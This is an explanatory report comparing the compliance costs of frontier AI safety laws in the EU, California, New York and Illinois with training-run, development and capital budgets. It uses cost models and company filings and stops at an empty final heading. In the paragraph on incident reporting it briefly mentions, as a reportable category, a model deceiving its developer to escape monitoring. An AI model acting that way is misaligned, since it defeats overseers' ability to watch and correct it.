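# What frontier AI safety obligations cost compared with frontier development budgets

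## Which safety duties frontier developers face and what counts as their cost

Frontier AI safety obligations are legal duties on the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They require a company to assess whether its model could help cause severe harm, publish how it manages that risk, report serious incidents to a public authority and protect the model from theft. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics of these laws have argued that the expense will deter companies from developing frontier models. Checking that claim requires comparing the cost of the duties with the companies' development budgets, and both figures depend heavily on how they are defined.

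### Training compute and thresholds

Lawmakers wanted to identify frontier models before anyone had tested them, and most chose to do so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It is a rough proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for legislators, explains that progress has come mostly from using more resources in training, so the frontier models at any given time tend to be those trained with the most compute.

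The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", its label for the most capable class. The three US state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Most of the state duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company above the compute threshold that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company above the compute threshold still has to report incidents and publish a short transparency report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

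The EU has no revenue test, and the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's 2026 comparison of nine regulatory and voluntary frameworks, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

### The duties, law by law

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), details how to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

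The state duties in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois act of 2026 | California SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All providers of general-purpose models (Article 53); heavier duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP (Article 55) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train |
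| Documents | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; for systemic risk, a safety framework and a report on each model | Safety framework, transparency report for each model, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Safety and security protocol before training |
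| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing | No prescribed tests; the developer must follow its own framework | As California | As California, from 2028 | Assessment before release of whether the model could cause critical harm |
| Outside audits | No yearly compliance audit; the Code requires outside evaluators, with two exemptions | None | None | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, every year from 2026 |
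| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours |
| Security | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Framework must cover protection of unreleased model weights | As California | As California, from 2028 | Protections before training, plus the ability to shut the model down fully |
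| Status, December 2026 | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Never became law |

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main step beyond California and New York. California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the idea in response to opposition. Elsewhere the idea is still being drafted or studied. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a feasibility study of the same approach.

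The price of the Illinois audit depends on what the auditor must examine. The statute requires the auditor to check whether the company complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, and to write a detailed assessment of its internal controls. This takes more than reading published documents, since the company must also "comply with" its own framework and the auditor has a right to unredacted material. But nothing in the section requires the auditor to test the model again. The duty is therefore narrower than CSIS's heading for it, third-party model evaluations, which suggests outside experts probing the model for dangerous abilities. The first audits are due in 2028, so no developer has yet paid for one under this law.

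The EU Code comes closer to requiring outside model testing. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the reference entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require third-party evaluation.

The short state reporting deadlines, such as 72 hours, rarely apply, so they cost developers little beyond the staff who stand ready to meet them. Under all three state laws, a "critical safety incident" mostly means a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in property damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke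 this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The EU list is wider and includes infringements of fundamental rights and serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters).

### Four groups of cost

**Paperwork** is the most visible group and includes frameworks, model reports, quarterly summaries, disclosure statements and record-keeping. Under the Code, a developer's report on a model must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and keep technical documentation for ten years. Article 53 requires further documents for every general-purpose model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*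 (2024) lists them and notes that free open-source models are exempt from the technical documents unless they carry systemic risk. This group also includes government fees, as New York and Illinois divide the running costs of their oversight offices among the large developers.

**Testing and audits** cover the staff, computing power and outside specialists needed to find out what a model can do. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model cause harm or to break its safeguards. The Code calls for both, as well as open-ended testing. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. The developer bears the cost of the computing time and supervision this access requires.

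**Security** means protecting model weights, and the machines that hold them, from thieves and disloyal insiders. The Code's signatories specify which attackers they intend to withstand and build defences to match, which they may phase in as the model grows more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption could save companies behind the frontier a lot of money.

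**Delay and legal exposure** is the hardest group to quantify. A developer that has signed the Code may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable; otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or recall it. The reporting rules are more flexible. A company acting in good faith can release a model first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, if it sends an interim report without delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. None of the three state laws directly bans releasing a risky model, but they make a company's own commitments enforceable. If its framework commits it to hold back a model until certain safeguards exist, releasing the model before then exposes it to civil penalties.

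### Incremental cost and the disputed baseline

Much of this work was under way before any statute required it, so the total bill for safety is a poor measure of what a law costs. The better measure is incremental cost, meaning what the duty adds to what the developer would have spent without it:

*incremental cost = spending with the law − spending without the law*

Suppose a developer already spends $10 million a year on testing, and a new law requires testing that costs $11 million. The law adds $1 million to that developer's costs, but it adds $9 million for a competitor that had been spending $2 million.

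Nobody can observe what developers would have done without the law, but their existing practice is an obvious substitute. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the writing and publishing of safety frameworks as best practice, and New York's findings repeat the point almost word for word. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer meet the transparency duty with the system card or model card it may already publish alongside a model. CSIS reads the legislative record similarly, noting that the bills that mirrored industry practice passed and the heaviest ones failed. If existing practice is the baseline, the incremental cost for a leading developer is close to the cost of some extra reports.

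Existing voluntary practice is an imperfect baseline for two reasons. First, the same legislative findings state that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so the average hides companies with substantial work left to do. Second, governments influenced the voluntary practice. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution" in which companies and states shaped each other's standards. Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in May 2024, after the EU had negotiated its Act and while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. If a company began testing partly because it expected a legal duty, a baseline from the year before the law took effect already includes some of the law's cost, and an estimate that uses it will be too low. Attributing the whole testing budget to the law is the larger error, though, because companies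 also test models for their own reasons, such as avoiding a product that embarrasses them or harms a customer.

A law can also impose a cost without changing what a company currently does. Suppose the developer above now spends $11 million on testing, and a year later a rival skips its tests and ships sooner. Without the law, the developer would have cut its testing to $6 million. The law prevents that cut, so it costs the developer $5 million that year, even though the developer's accounts show no increase. The option to cut testing is worth more the more likely the developer was to use it. A company that would have kept testing anyway loses nothing, and it may even gain if the law holds its rivals to the same standard.

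The rules differ in how far they limit a developer's freedom to change or drop its safety framework. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer must have a framework and follow it, but can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Code is stricter because signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art". The required spending can therefore rise as testing methods improve, even if the text of the Code stays the same.

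The California, New York and Illinois laws also overlap, so adding up cost estimates that each consider one law alone would count the same framework three times. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. A company that has written a framework for California can largely reuse it in New York, where the main additions are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs. New York's regulator also has the power to write further reporting rules. The main addition in Illinois is the audit.

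Federal law could reduce the total further. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois can all accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and that Illinois can also accept it for frameworks and audits. As of September 2026, Congress had passed no such standard.

### The compliance share

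To set the cost against a budget, divide one by the other:

*compliance share = compliance cost ÷ development spending*

"Development spending" can mean several things. The narrowest is the cost of the final training run, the computing for the single run that produced the model. Development cost adds the earlier experiments, the research staff and energy. Capital expenditure is broader again and includes chips and data centres that serve many models and customers. With invented round figures for one company, and the testing example from above, the choice looks like this:

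| | Final training run, $100 million | Development cost, $1 billion | Capital expenditure, $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost, $1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| All required testing, $11 million | 11% | 1.1% | 0.022% |

Every cell in the table covers the same company and the same law, but the cost ratios differ by a factor of 5,500. Someone can make the duties look very expensive by dividing the whole testing budget by the cost of one training run, or trivial by dividing only the cost the law adds by the cost of a data-centre programme.

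Development cost is usually the fairest denominator for judging whether safety obligations would deter a company from building a frontier model, because the company has to pay for the failed experiments and the researchers too. Capital expenditure is the weakest, since most of those assets would exist to serve customers whether or not the company trained another model. The safety cost and the spending it is compared with also have to cover the same period. Comparing the cost of a yearly audit with that of a single training run will mislead if the company trains four models a year, or one every two years.

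Under the state laws, a large frontier developer by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so each $1 million of yearly compliance cost is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The EU rules have no minimum revenue, so the same cost could be a larger share for a developer they cover.

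## What it costs to develop a frontier model

Frontier developers rarely publish what a model cost to make. Most figures come from outsiders who count chips or compile press reports and, more recently, from the filings AI companies make before going public. The spending figures against which compliance costs could be measured range from $40 million, for one training run in 2023, to about $700 billion, which the large cloud companies planned to spend on data centres and equipment in 2026.

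### One training run

When a company already has its researchers and method and is deciding whether to train one more model, the cost of the final training run is roughly what it would save by not training that model. This makes it a suitable figure to compare with the cost of a duty that applies to every new model.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, made the estimates that later work still cites. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University, studied 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Developers use their chips for years, so it would make little sense to charge one run with the full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues charged it only with the value the chips lost while the run lasted:

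*hardware cost of a run = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the assumed yearly rate at which chips lose value, based on how quickly newer chips offer more performance for the money. The loss compounds, so a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year, not 68%. The starting value includes the chip's share of the cost of the server and network cables. For example, a hypothetical $30,000 chip that spends 90 days on a training run adds about $2,400 to the cost, and 10,000 such chips add about $24 million, before electricity.

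By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. They were the two most expensive publicly announced training runs at the time. The team also used a simpler method, multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices, which gave figures about twice as high on average. The team thinks these figures are too high for companies that own their chips or rent them on private terms. The choice of method alone can therefore double the estimated cost of a run and halve the compliance share calculated from it.

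The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the charge for the training run. A new developer that could not rent hardware would have to raise that sum before training, though it would still own the machines afterwards.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continued from GPT-4, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would get close to that figure within the year. At this rate of growth, a safety obligation with a fixed cost per model shrinks by more than half each year as a share of the cost of the run. That share falls more slowly, or not at all, if the obligation's cost grows with the model, as it does for testing that uses a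 lot of computing.

Few recent sources estimate the cost of a single run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the growth in leading-edge costs at two to three and a half times a year, but it cites Cottier and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind the models OpenAI developed in 2024, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. The 2.4-fold annual trend would put the largest single run at $230 million by March 2025, or about $460 million at cloud prices. The two estimates are compatible, since OpenAI's $500 million covers several models, but neither is precise enough to date the first billion-dollar run.

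### Experiments, failures and staff

A company deciding whether to compete at the frontier at all has to look beyond the final run to the whole development cost.

Cottier and colleagues estimated this wider development cost for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that total computing during development was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. For staff, they counted the contributors listed on each model's paper, assumed that a typical one spent about 20% of a working week on the project, and multiplied by pay with a median of $330,000 a year, including company shares. The allowance for computing covers evaluation as well as experiments, so the development cost already includes some safety testing.

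| Part of development cost | Share across the four models |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 47–64% |
| Research and engineering staff, with company shares | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, the team's June 2024 summary, gives a slightly wider range for hardware, at 47–67%. The staff share is the least certain of the three. It falls to between a fifth and a third when equity is excluded, and the highest figure, 49%, is for Gemini Ultra, which the team regards as unusual. Google makes its own chips cheaply, and its paper listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

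Hardware costs across all of GPT-4's development were $90 million, up from $4 million for GPT-3. If hardware made up 47–64% of the total, GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop, roughly four times the cost of its final training run. A safety obligation costing $1 million would have equalled 2.5% of the cost of that run, but only 0.5–0.7% of the development cost. Even the development estimate is too low, because it excludes data-centre buildings, operations staff and purchased training data.

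The final training run now looks like a smaller share of development costs than that. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which final runs made up 9.6%. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of final runs by converting the training compute of each company's published models into dollars, using assumed rental prices and chip efficiency. Final runs came to 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model family, Hailuo, and drops to 12.2% without it.

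These shares imply that research computing costs between four and ten times as much as the final runs, which is above the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Part of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues aimed to count only the work that led to one model, while a company's research budget also pays for ideas that may help a later model or none. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of spending is larger than their share of computation. Not every experiment can be assigned to a particular model, so any figure for the development cost of a single model depends partly on convention. Comparing the annual cost of safety obligations with annual development spending avoids this problem.

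A company that follows the leaders can skip some of the exploration and reach a given level of capability for less money. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

### Company accounts

Company-wide research and development spending suits the question of whether a developer can absorb a yearly bill. It includes every model under development and the permanent staff. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies in early 2026:

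| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their listing documents. Those for Anthropic came from press reports of its internal projections. Epoch AI called them somewhat speculative, but they have held up well. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange, made its accounts public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company-research firm's profile that draws on the filing and its first amendment, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and computing and infrastructure costs of $4.381 billion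 for the first nine months of that year. Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for these costs over the whole year would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible because the company spent about $3.4 billion in the next quarter.

The 2026 figures are far larger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines the 2 November amendment, which added the third quarter, and notes that these interim accounts are unaudited.

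| $ billion | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Research and development cost $9.74 billion in the first half, according to a chart caption in the trade magazine R&D World. This figure overlaps with the computing figure, so adding them would count some spending twice.

Operating profit would be a poor denominator because it can change too much between quarters. Anthropic made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice for well above its long-term contract prices and booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. A safety obligation costing $10 million would be about 1% of second-quarter profit, but the same calculation would be meaningless for the third quarter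 because there was no profit.

Splitting the computing bill between building models and serving customers is harder. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and plans it as a total, so the split has to be inferred. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated from the financial statements that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 62% in 2025 and 73% in the first half of 2026 therefore went to other uses.

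The 73% covers all computing except what serves paying customers. Besides research, it includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and use by Anthropic's own staff in their work. Gan accepts that research alone could be below 64%. The 73% comes to $6.5 billion of the first half's computing, which leaves about $3.2 billion for salaries and other costs if all of it fell within the research and development budget. For 2025, Epoch AI worked back from Anthropic's reported gross margin and estimated that serving users took 40% of computing, close to Gan's ceiling of 38%. These comparisons make the 73% plausible but don't prove it, and they don't cover the third quarter, when the computing bill jumped from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion.

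In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $13 billion a year on computing that did not serve paying customers. If it spent a tenth of that on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would cost about $1.3 billion a year for all its models together. One billion dollars is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for a very large run at the end of 2026, and probably a high one for a typical frontier model.

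Anthropic's spending is not unusually large. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Gan cites estimates that research took about half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025, down from three quarters in 2024, which would put its 2025 research computing at about $8 billion. Both companies' spending on computing is also growing faster than the cost of single training runs did up to 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts that growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023.

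The filing also lists purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but this total is a poor measure of what it costs Anthropic to develop a model. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the total falls due between 2031 and 2045. The money will pay for serving customers as well as for research, and much of it will go towards models that nobody has designed yet. Some of the computing contracts can also be ended early. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, which is more than $100 million every three days, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

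### Capital expenditure

The largest published figures are for capital expenditure. In February, *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) put the combined 2026 spending plans of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $660 billion to $690 billion, almost twice as much as in 2025. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported a total of nearly $700 billion for the large cloud companies.

These totals are useful for questions about the whole industry, such as whether investors are still willing to finance AI while lawmakers add safety duties, but they are close to useless for estimating the cost of one model. Axios points out that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity and to the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the rest buys machines that never train a frontier model. Google rents computing to outside customers and Meta runs recommender systems,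 and Epoch AI guesses that each company's frontier laboratory may use about half of the company's computing. Even the five frontier developers with the most computing together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so the capital expenditure behind their models appears in the accounts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, although the safety laws put the duties on the developer. Adding Anthropic's computing bill to Google's capital expenditure counts some of the same chips twice, because Anthropic's payments help Google recover what it spent on them.

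### Three duties against six budgets

The table below shows three illustrative round sums as shares of the budgets above. They are not estimates of what any law costs. Each sum is a cost per model in the two rows for a single run and a cost per year in the other rows. The Anthropic budget is double the company's research and development spending in the first half of 2026, which probably understates the full year because its computing costs were still rising. The $5 billion for OpenAI excludes staff and is two years old, so the shares in that row are somewhat high for a leading developer today.

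| Budget | Amount | $1 million duty | $10 million duty | $100 million duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final run: GPT-4, 2023 | $40 million | 2.5% | 25% | 250% |
| All final runs: OpenAI, 2024 | $500 million | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| One final run: forecast for the start of 2027 | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Development, research computing only: OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Company-wide research and development: Anthropic, 2026 | $19.5 billion | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
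| Capital expenditure: large cloud companies, 2026 | $700 billion | 0.00014% | 0.0014% | 0.014% |

To reach 1% of Anthropic's yearly research and development spending, a duty would have to cost about $195 million a year.

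## Cost models that add up staff, testing and paperwork

One way to estimate the cost of a safety duty is to list the tasks it creates, work out how many people each task needs and for how long, and multiply by their pay. Few analysts have tried this for frontier models. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, made the most detailed attempt in its 2023 memo *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*. It estimated that the strictest rules then under negotiation in Brussels would cost between 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

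### The Future Society's estimate

The memo appeared in December 2023, shortly before the last round of EU negotiations on the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted an Article 28b that would apply to the maker of any "foundation model", the term then in use for a general-purpose model. The maker would have to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test the model throughout development, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for checking that the company follows the rules. The Future Society estimated the cost of this text because it was the most demanding version under negotiation.

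The shares and most of the amounts below are The Future Society's own, and the rest follow from its assumptions.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €508,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €161,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
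| Total compliance cost | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €234 million | €457 million | €1.99 billion |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

In the 10^24 column, for example, The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation would take five extra staff for three months: three operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year and two researchers on €424,906. The researchers' salary was the highest The Future Society could find, and came from an Anthropic job advertisement for a red-team researcher.

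*(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) × 3/12 ≈ €362,500*

The external evaluation lasts one month and takes ten expert-days at $3,000 each, or about €27,600. During that month, the developer assigns one officer and a half-time researcher to help the evaluators, which costs about €34,400. A fixed fee of €30,000 covers the evaluator's other costs. The Future Society based this fee on the price of safety certification in other industries, which ranges from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. It also assumed that one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation.

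*(€27,600 + €34,400 + €30,000) × 1.1 ≈ €101,000*

Documentation adds €30,000 and the quality management system €330,000. Both figures come from earlier work for the European Commission on much smaller AI products. The total compliance cost is 1.36% of the investment. The published figure of 1.34% is the compliance cost as a share of the investment and compliance cost combined.

Model size affects each part of the compliance cost differently. Internal evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute, rising from four months at 10^25 FLOP to just over five at 10^26. Up to the size of GPT-4, external evaluation costs more for larger models only because they are assumed to fail more often and need a repeat evaluation. The chance of a repeat rises from 10% to 50% at 10^25 FLOP, 75% for GPT-4 and 90% at 10^26, but most of the last increase in cost comes from each evaluation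 lasting three months instead of one. Documentation and quality management cost the same for every model. From the smallest model to the largest, the compliance cost rises by a factor of 1.7 and the investment by a factor of 33.

The growth assumption for internal evaluation is the weakest of these, since The Future Society supported it only by saying that it fits observed practice. Doubling the length of the evaluation with each tenfold increase in compute would raise the share at 10^26 only from 0.07% to 0.11%. If the work instead grew in proportion to compute, internal evaluation would cost €36 million at 10^26 and the share would be about 1.9%, higher than for the smallest model.

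### Work that the estimate does not price

The Future Society counted only the work that Article 28b would add. It assumed that every affected company already had a red team and fine-tuned its models to filter harmful speech. A developer that did neither would pay more, but the memo doesn't give a figure for this.

The estimates also leave out some costs of the added work. Both evaluation estimates consist of pay and fees, with no separate allowance for computing, although testing a model means running it many times. The Future Society did not estimate the cost of the adequate cybersecurity and training data checks that Article 28b required. It also left out incident reporting and legal liability.

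The cost model also leaves out the cost of delay. Under The Future Society's assumptions, a developer at 10^26 FLOP would need an average of 1.9 external evaluations of three months each, or 5.7 months in all. The estimate includes pay for the people who work on the evaluations, but not the revenue the developer would lose if it had to delay release until the evaluations were finished.

The Act that passed has no Article 28b. The Future Society called its estimate an "upper bound" on how onerous the rules for general-purpose models could be, but the estimate leaves out several of the Code of Practice's requirements, such as incident reports and free access for outside evaluators. On the other hand, most models in the column with the highest share now fall below the threshold for the heavier duties.

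The Future Society also had an interest in a low figure. In the same memo, it "confidently" recommended rules for AI models above 10^24 FLOP that were stricter than those under negotiation. Its pay assumptions are high, as San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times European ones. But overestimating five people's pay cannot offset entire categories of expense that the cost model leaves at zero.

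### What the cost is divided by

The low percentages depend even more on the denominator. The Future Society divided compliance costs by a development budget that included the full purchase price of the hardware. For GPT-4, that budget included €289 million for about 25,000 chips, €124 million for networking and other equipment, €41 million for a year's staff and €2 million for energy. It argued that capital is the bottleneck at the frontier because cloud providers often had no cluster large enough to rent.

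The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what a newcomer must raise, but a poor measure of what a model costs, because the same chips can train GPT-4's successor. Most of the evaluation work would have to be redone for that successor. The Future Society defended the comparison by pointing out that compliance has lasting value too, such as a better reputation with business customers. The quality management system is reusable, but it accounts for only about a third of GPT-4's compliance cost.

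Other denominators give very different results for the same compliance costs. At the memo's exchange rate, those costs are $1.11 million for GPT-4 and $1.53 million at 10^26 FLOP. The cost of GPT-4's final run is from Epoch AI's database, as cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The cost of a run at 10^26 FLOP is an estimate for mid-2024 by the researchers Heim and Koessler, cited in *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer written while California's bill was pending.

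| Denominator | Amount | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: hardware purchase, as estimated by Cottier and colleagues | $800 million | 0.14% |
| GPT-4: The Future Society's total investment | $494 million | 0.22% |
| GPT-4: development cost | $140–190 million | 0.6–0.8% |
| GPT-4: final training run | $41 million | 2.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP: The Future Society's total investment | $2.15 billion | 0.07% |
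| 10^26 FLOP: training run in mid-2024 | $70 million | 2.2% |

The gap at 10^26 FLOP is about thirtyfold. Part of it is the difference between the cost of buying chips and the cost of using them for the months of a training run. The rest arises because The Future Society scaled the price of the A100 chips used for GPT-4 in proportion to compute, ignoring that newer chips do the same computation for less money.

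The assumption about staff costs may understate the compliance share for smaller models. The Future Society took half of OpenAI's 2022 staff spending, €41 million, and applied it to every model, so staff make up two thirds of the investment at 10^24 FLOP. If a developer could build such a model with a quarter of that staff budget, the compliance share would double to 2.8%.

GPT-4 compliance would have to cost €4.6 million, about 4.4 times the estimate, to reach 1% of investment as The Future Society measures it. To reach 1% of GPT-4's development cost, it would have to cost only 1.3 to 1.7 times the estimate. The estimate is already at least 1% of the cost of the final training run. The claim that compliance cost under 1% of GPT-4's budget can therefore withstand a large error in the estimate only if the company had to buy its hardware.

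### A larger testing team in 2026

More recent estimates suggest that The Future Society underestimated the cost of outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies' safety and security practices. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit would take a few weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level might cost $1 million or more. The third and fourth, which need continuous access and specialised technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced frontier AI.

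These audits examine a company as well as its models, so they are broader than the evaluations in The Future Society's cost model. If a $3 million audit replaced the $174,000 external evaluation in the GPT-4 calculation, the share would rise to only 0.8% of the memo's investment figure.

A modern estimate could differ most in the cost of the internal team. The illustration below keeps The Future Society's salaries and its mix of researchers and officers but assumes fifty people working for six months. It also assumes a $3 million audit and includes a year's maintenance of the quality management system, which the original estimate left out. The team size of fifty is invented, chosen to be ten times the original.

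| | The Future Society, 10^26 FLOP | Illustration for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | $0.70 million (5 people, 5.3 months) | $7.8 million (50 people, 6 months) |
| External evaluation or audit | $0.44 million | $3 million |
| Documentation and quality management | $0.39 million | $0.47 million |
| Total | $1.53 million | $11.3 million |
| Share of a $500 million training programme | 0.3% | 2.3% |
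| Share of a $1 billion training run | 0.15% | 1.1% |

The $500 million is also a round number. Woodward and Rogoyski report estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for individual 2026 frontier training programmes, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The same $11.3 million is 0.06% of Anthropic's research and development spending at its 2026 rate, or 0.23% if the company put four models a year through this process.

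The law would account for only part of that sum. If the developer would have employed forty of the fifty testers anyway, the added cost falls to about $5 million, or 1% of a $500 million programme. These figures exclude computing, security and delay. An extra $10 million of computing for tests would change the total more than any plausible error in the salaries.

### An estimate from language models

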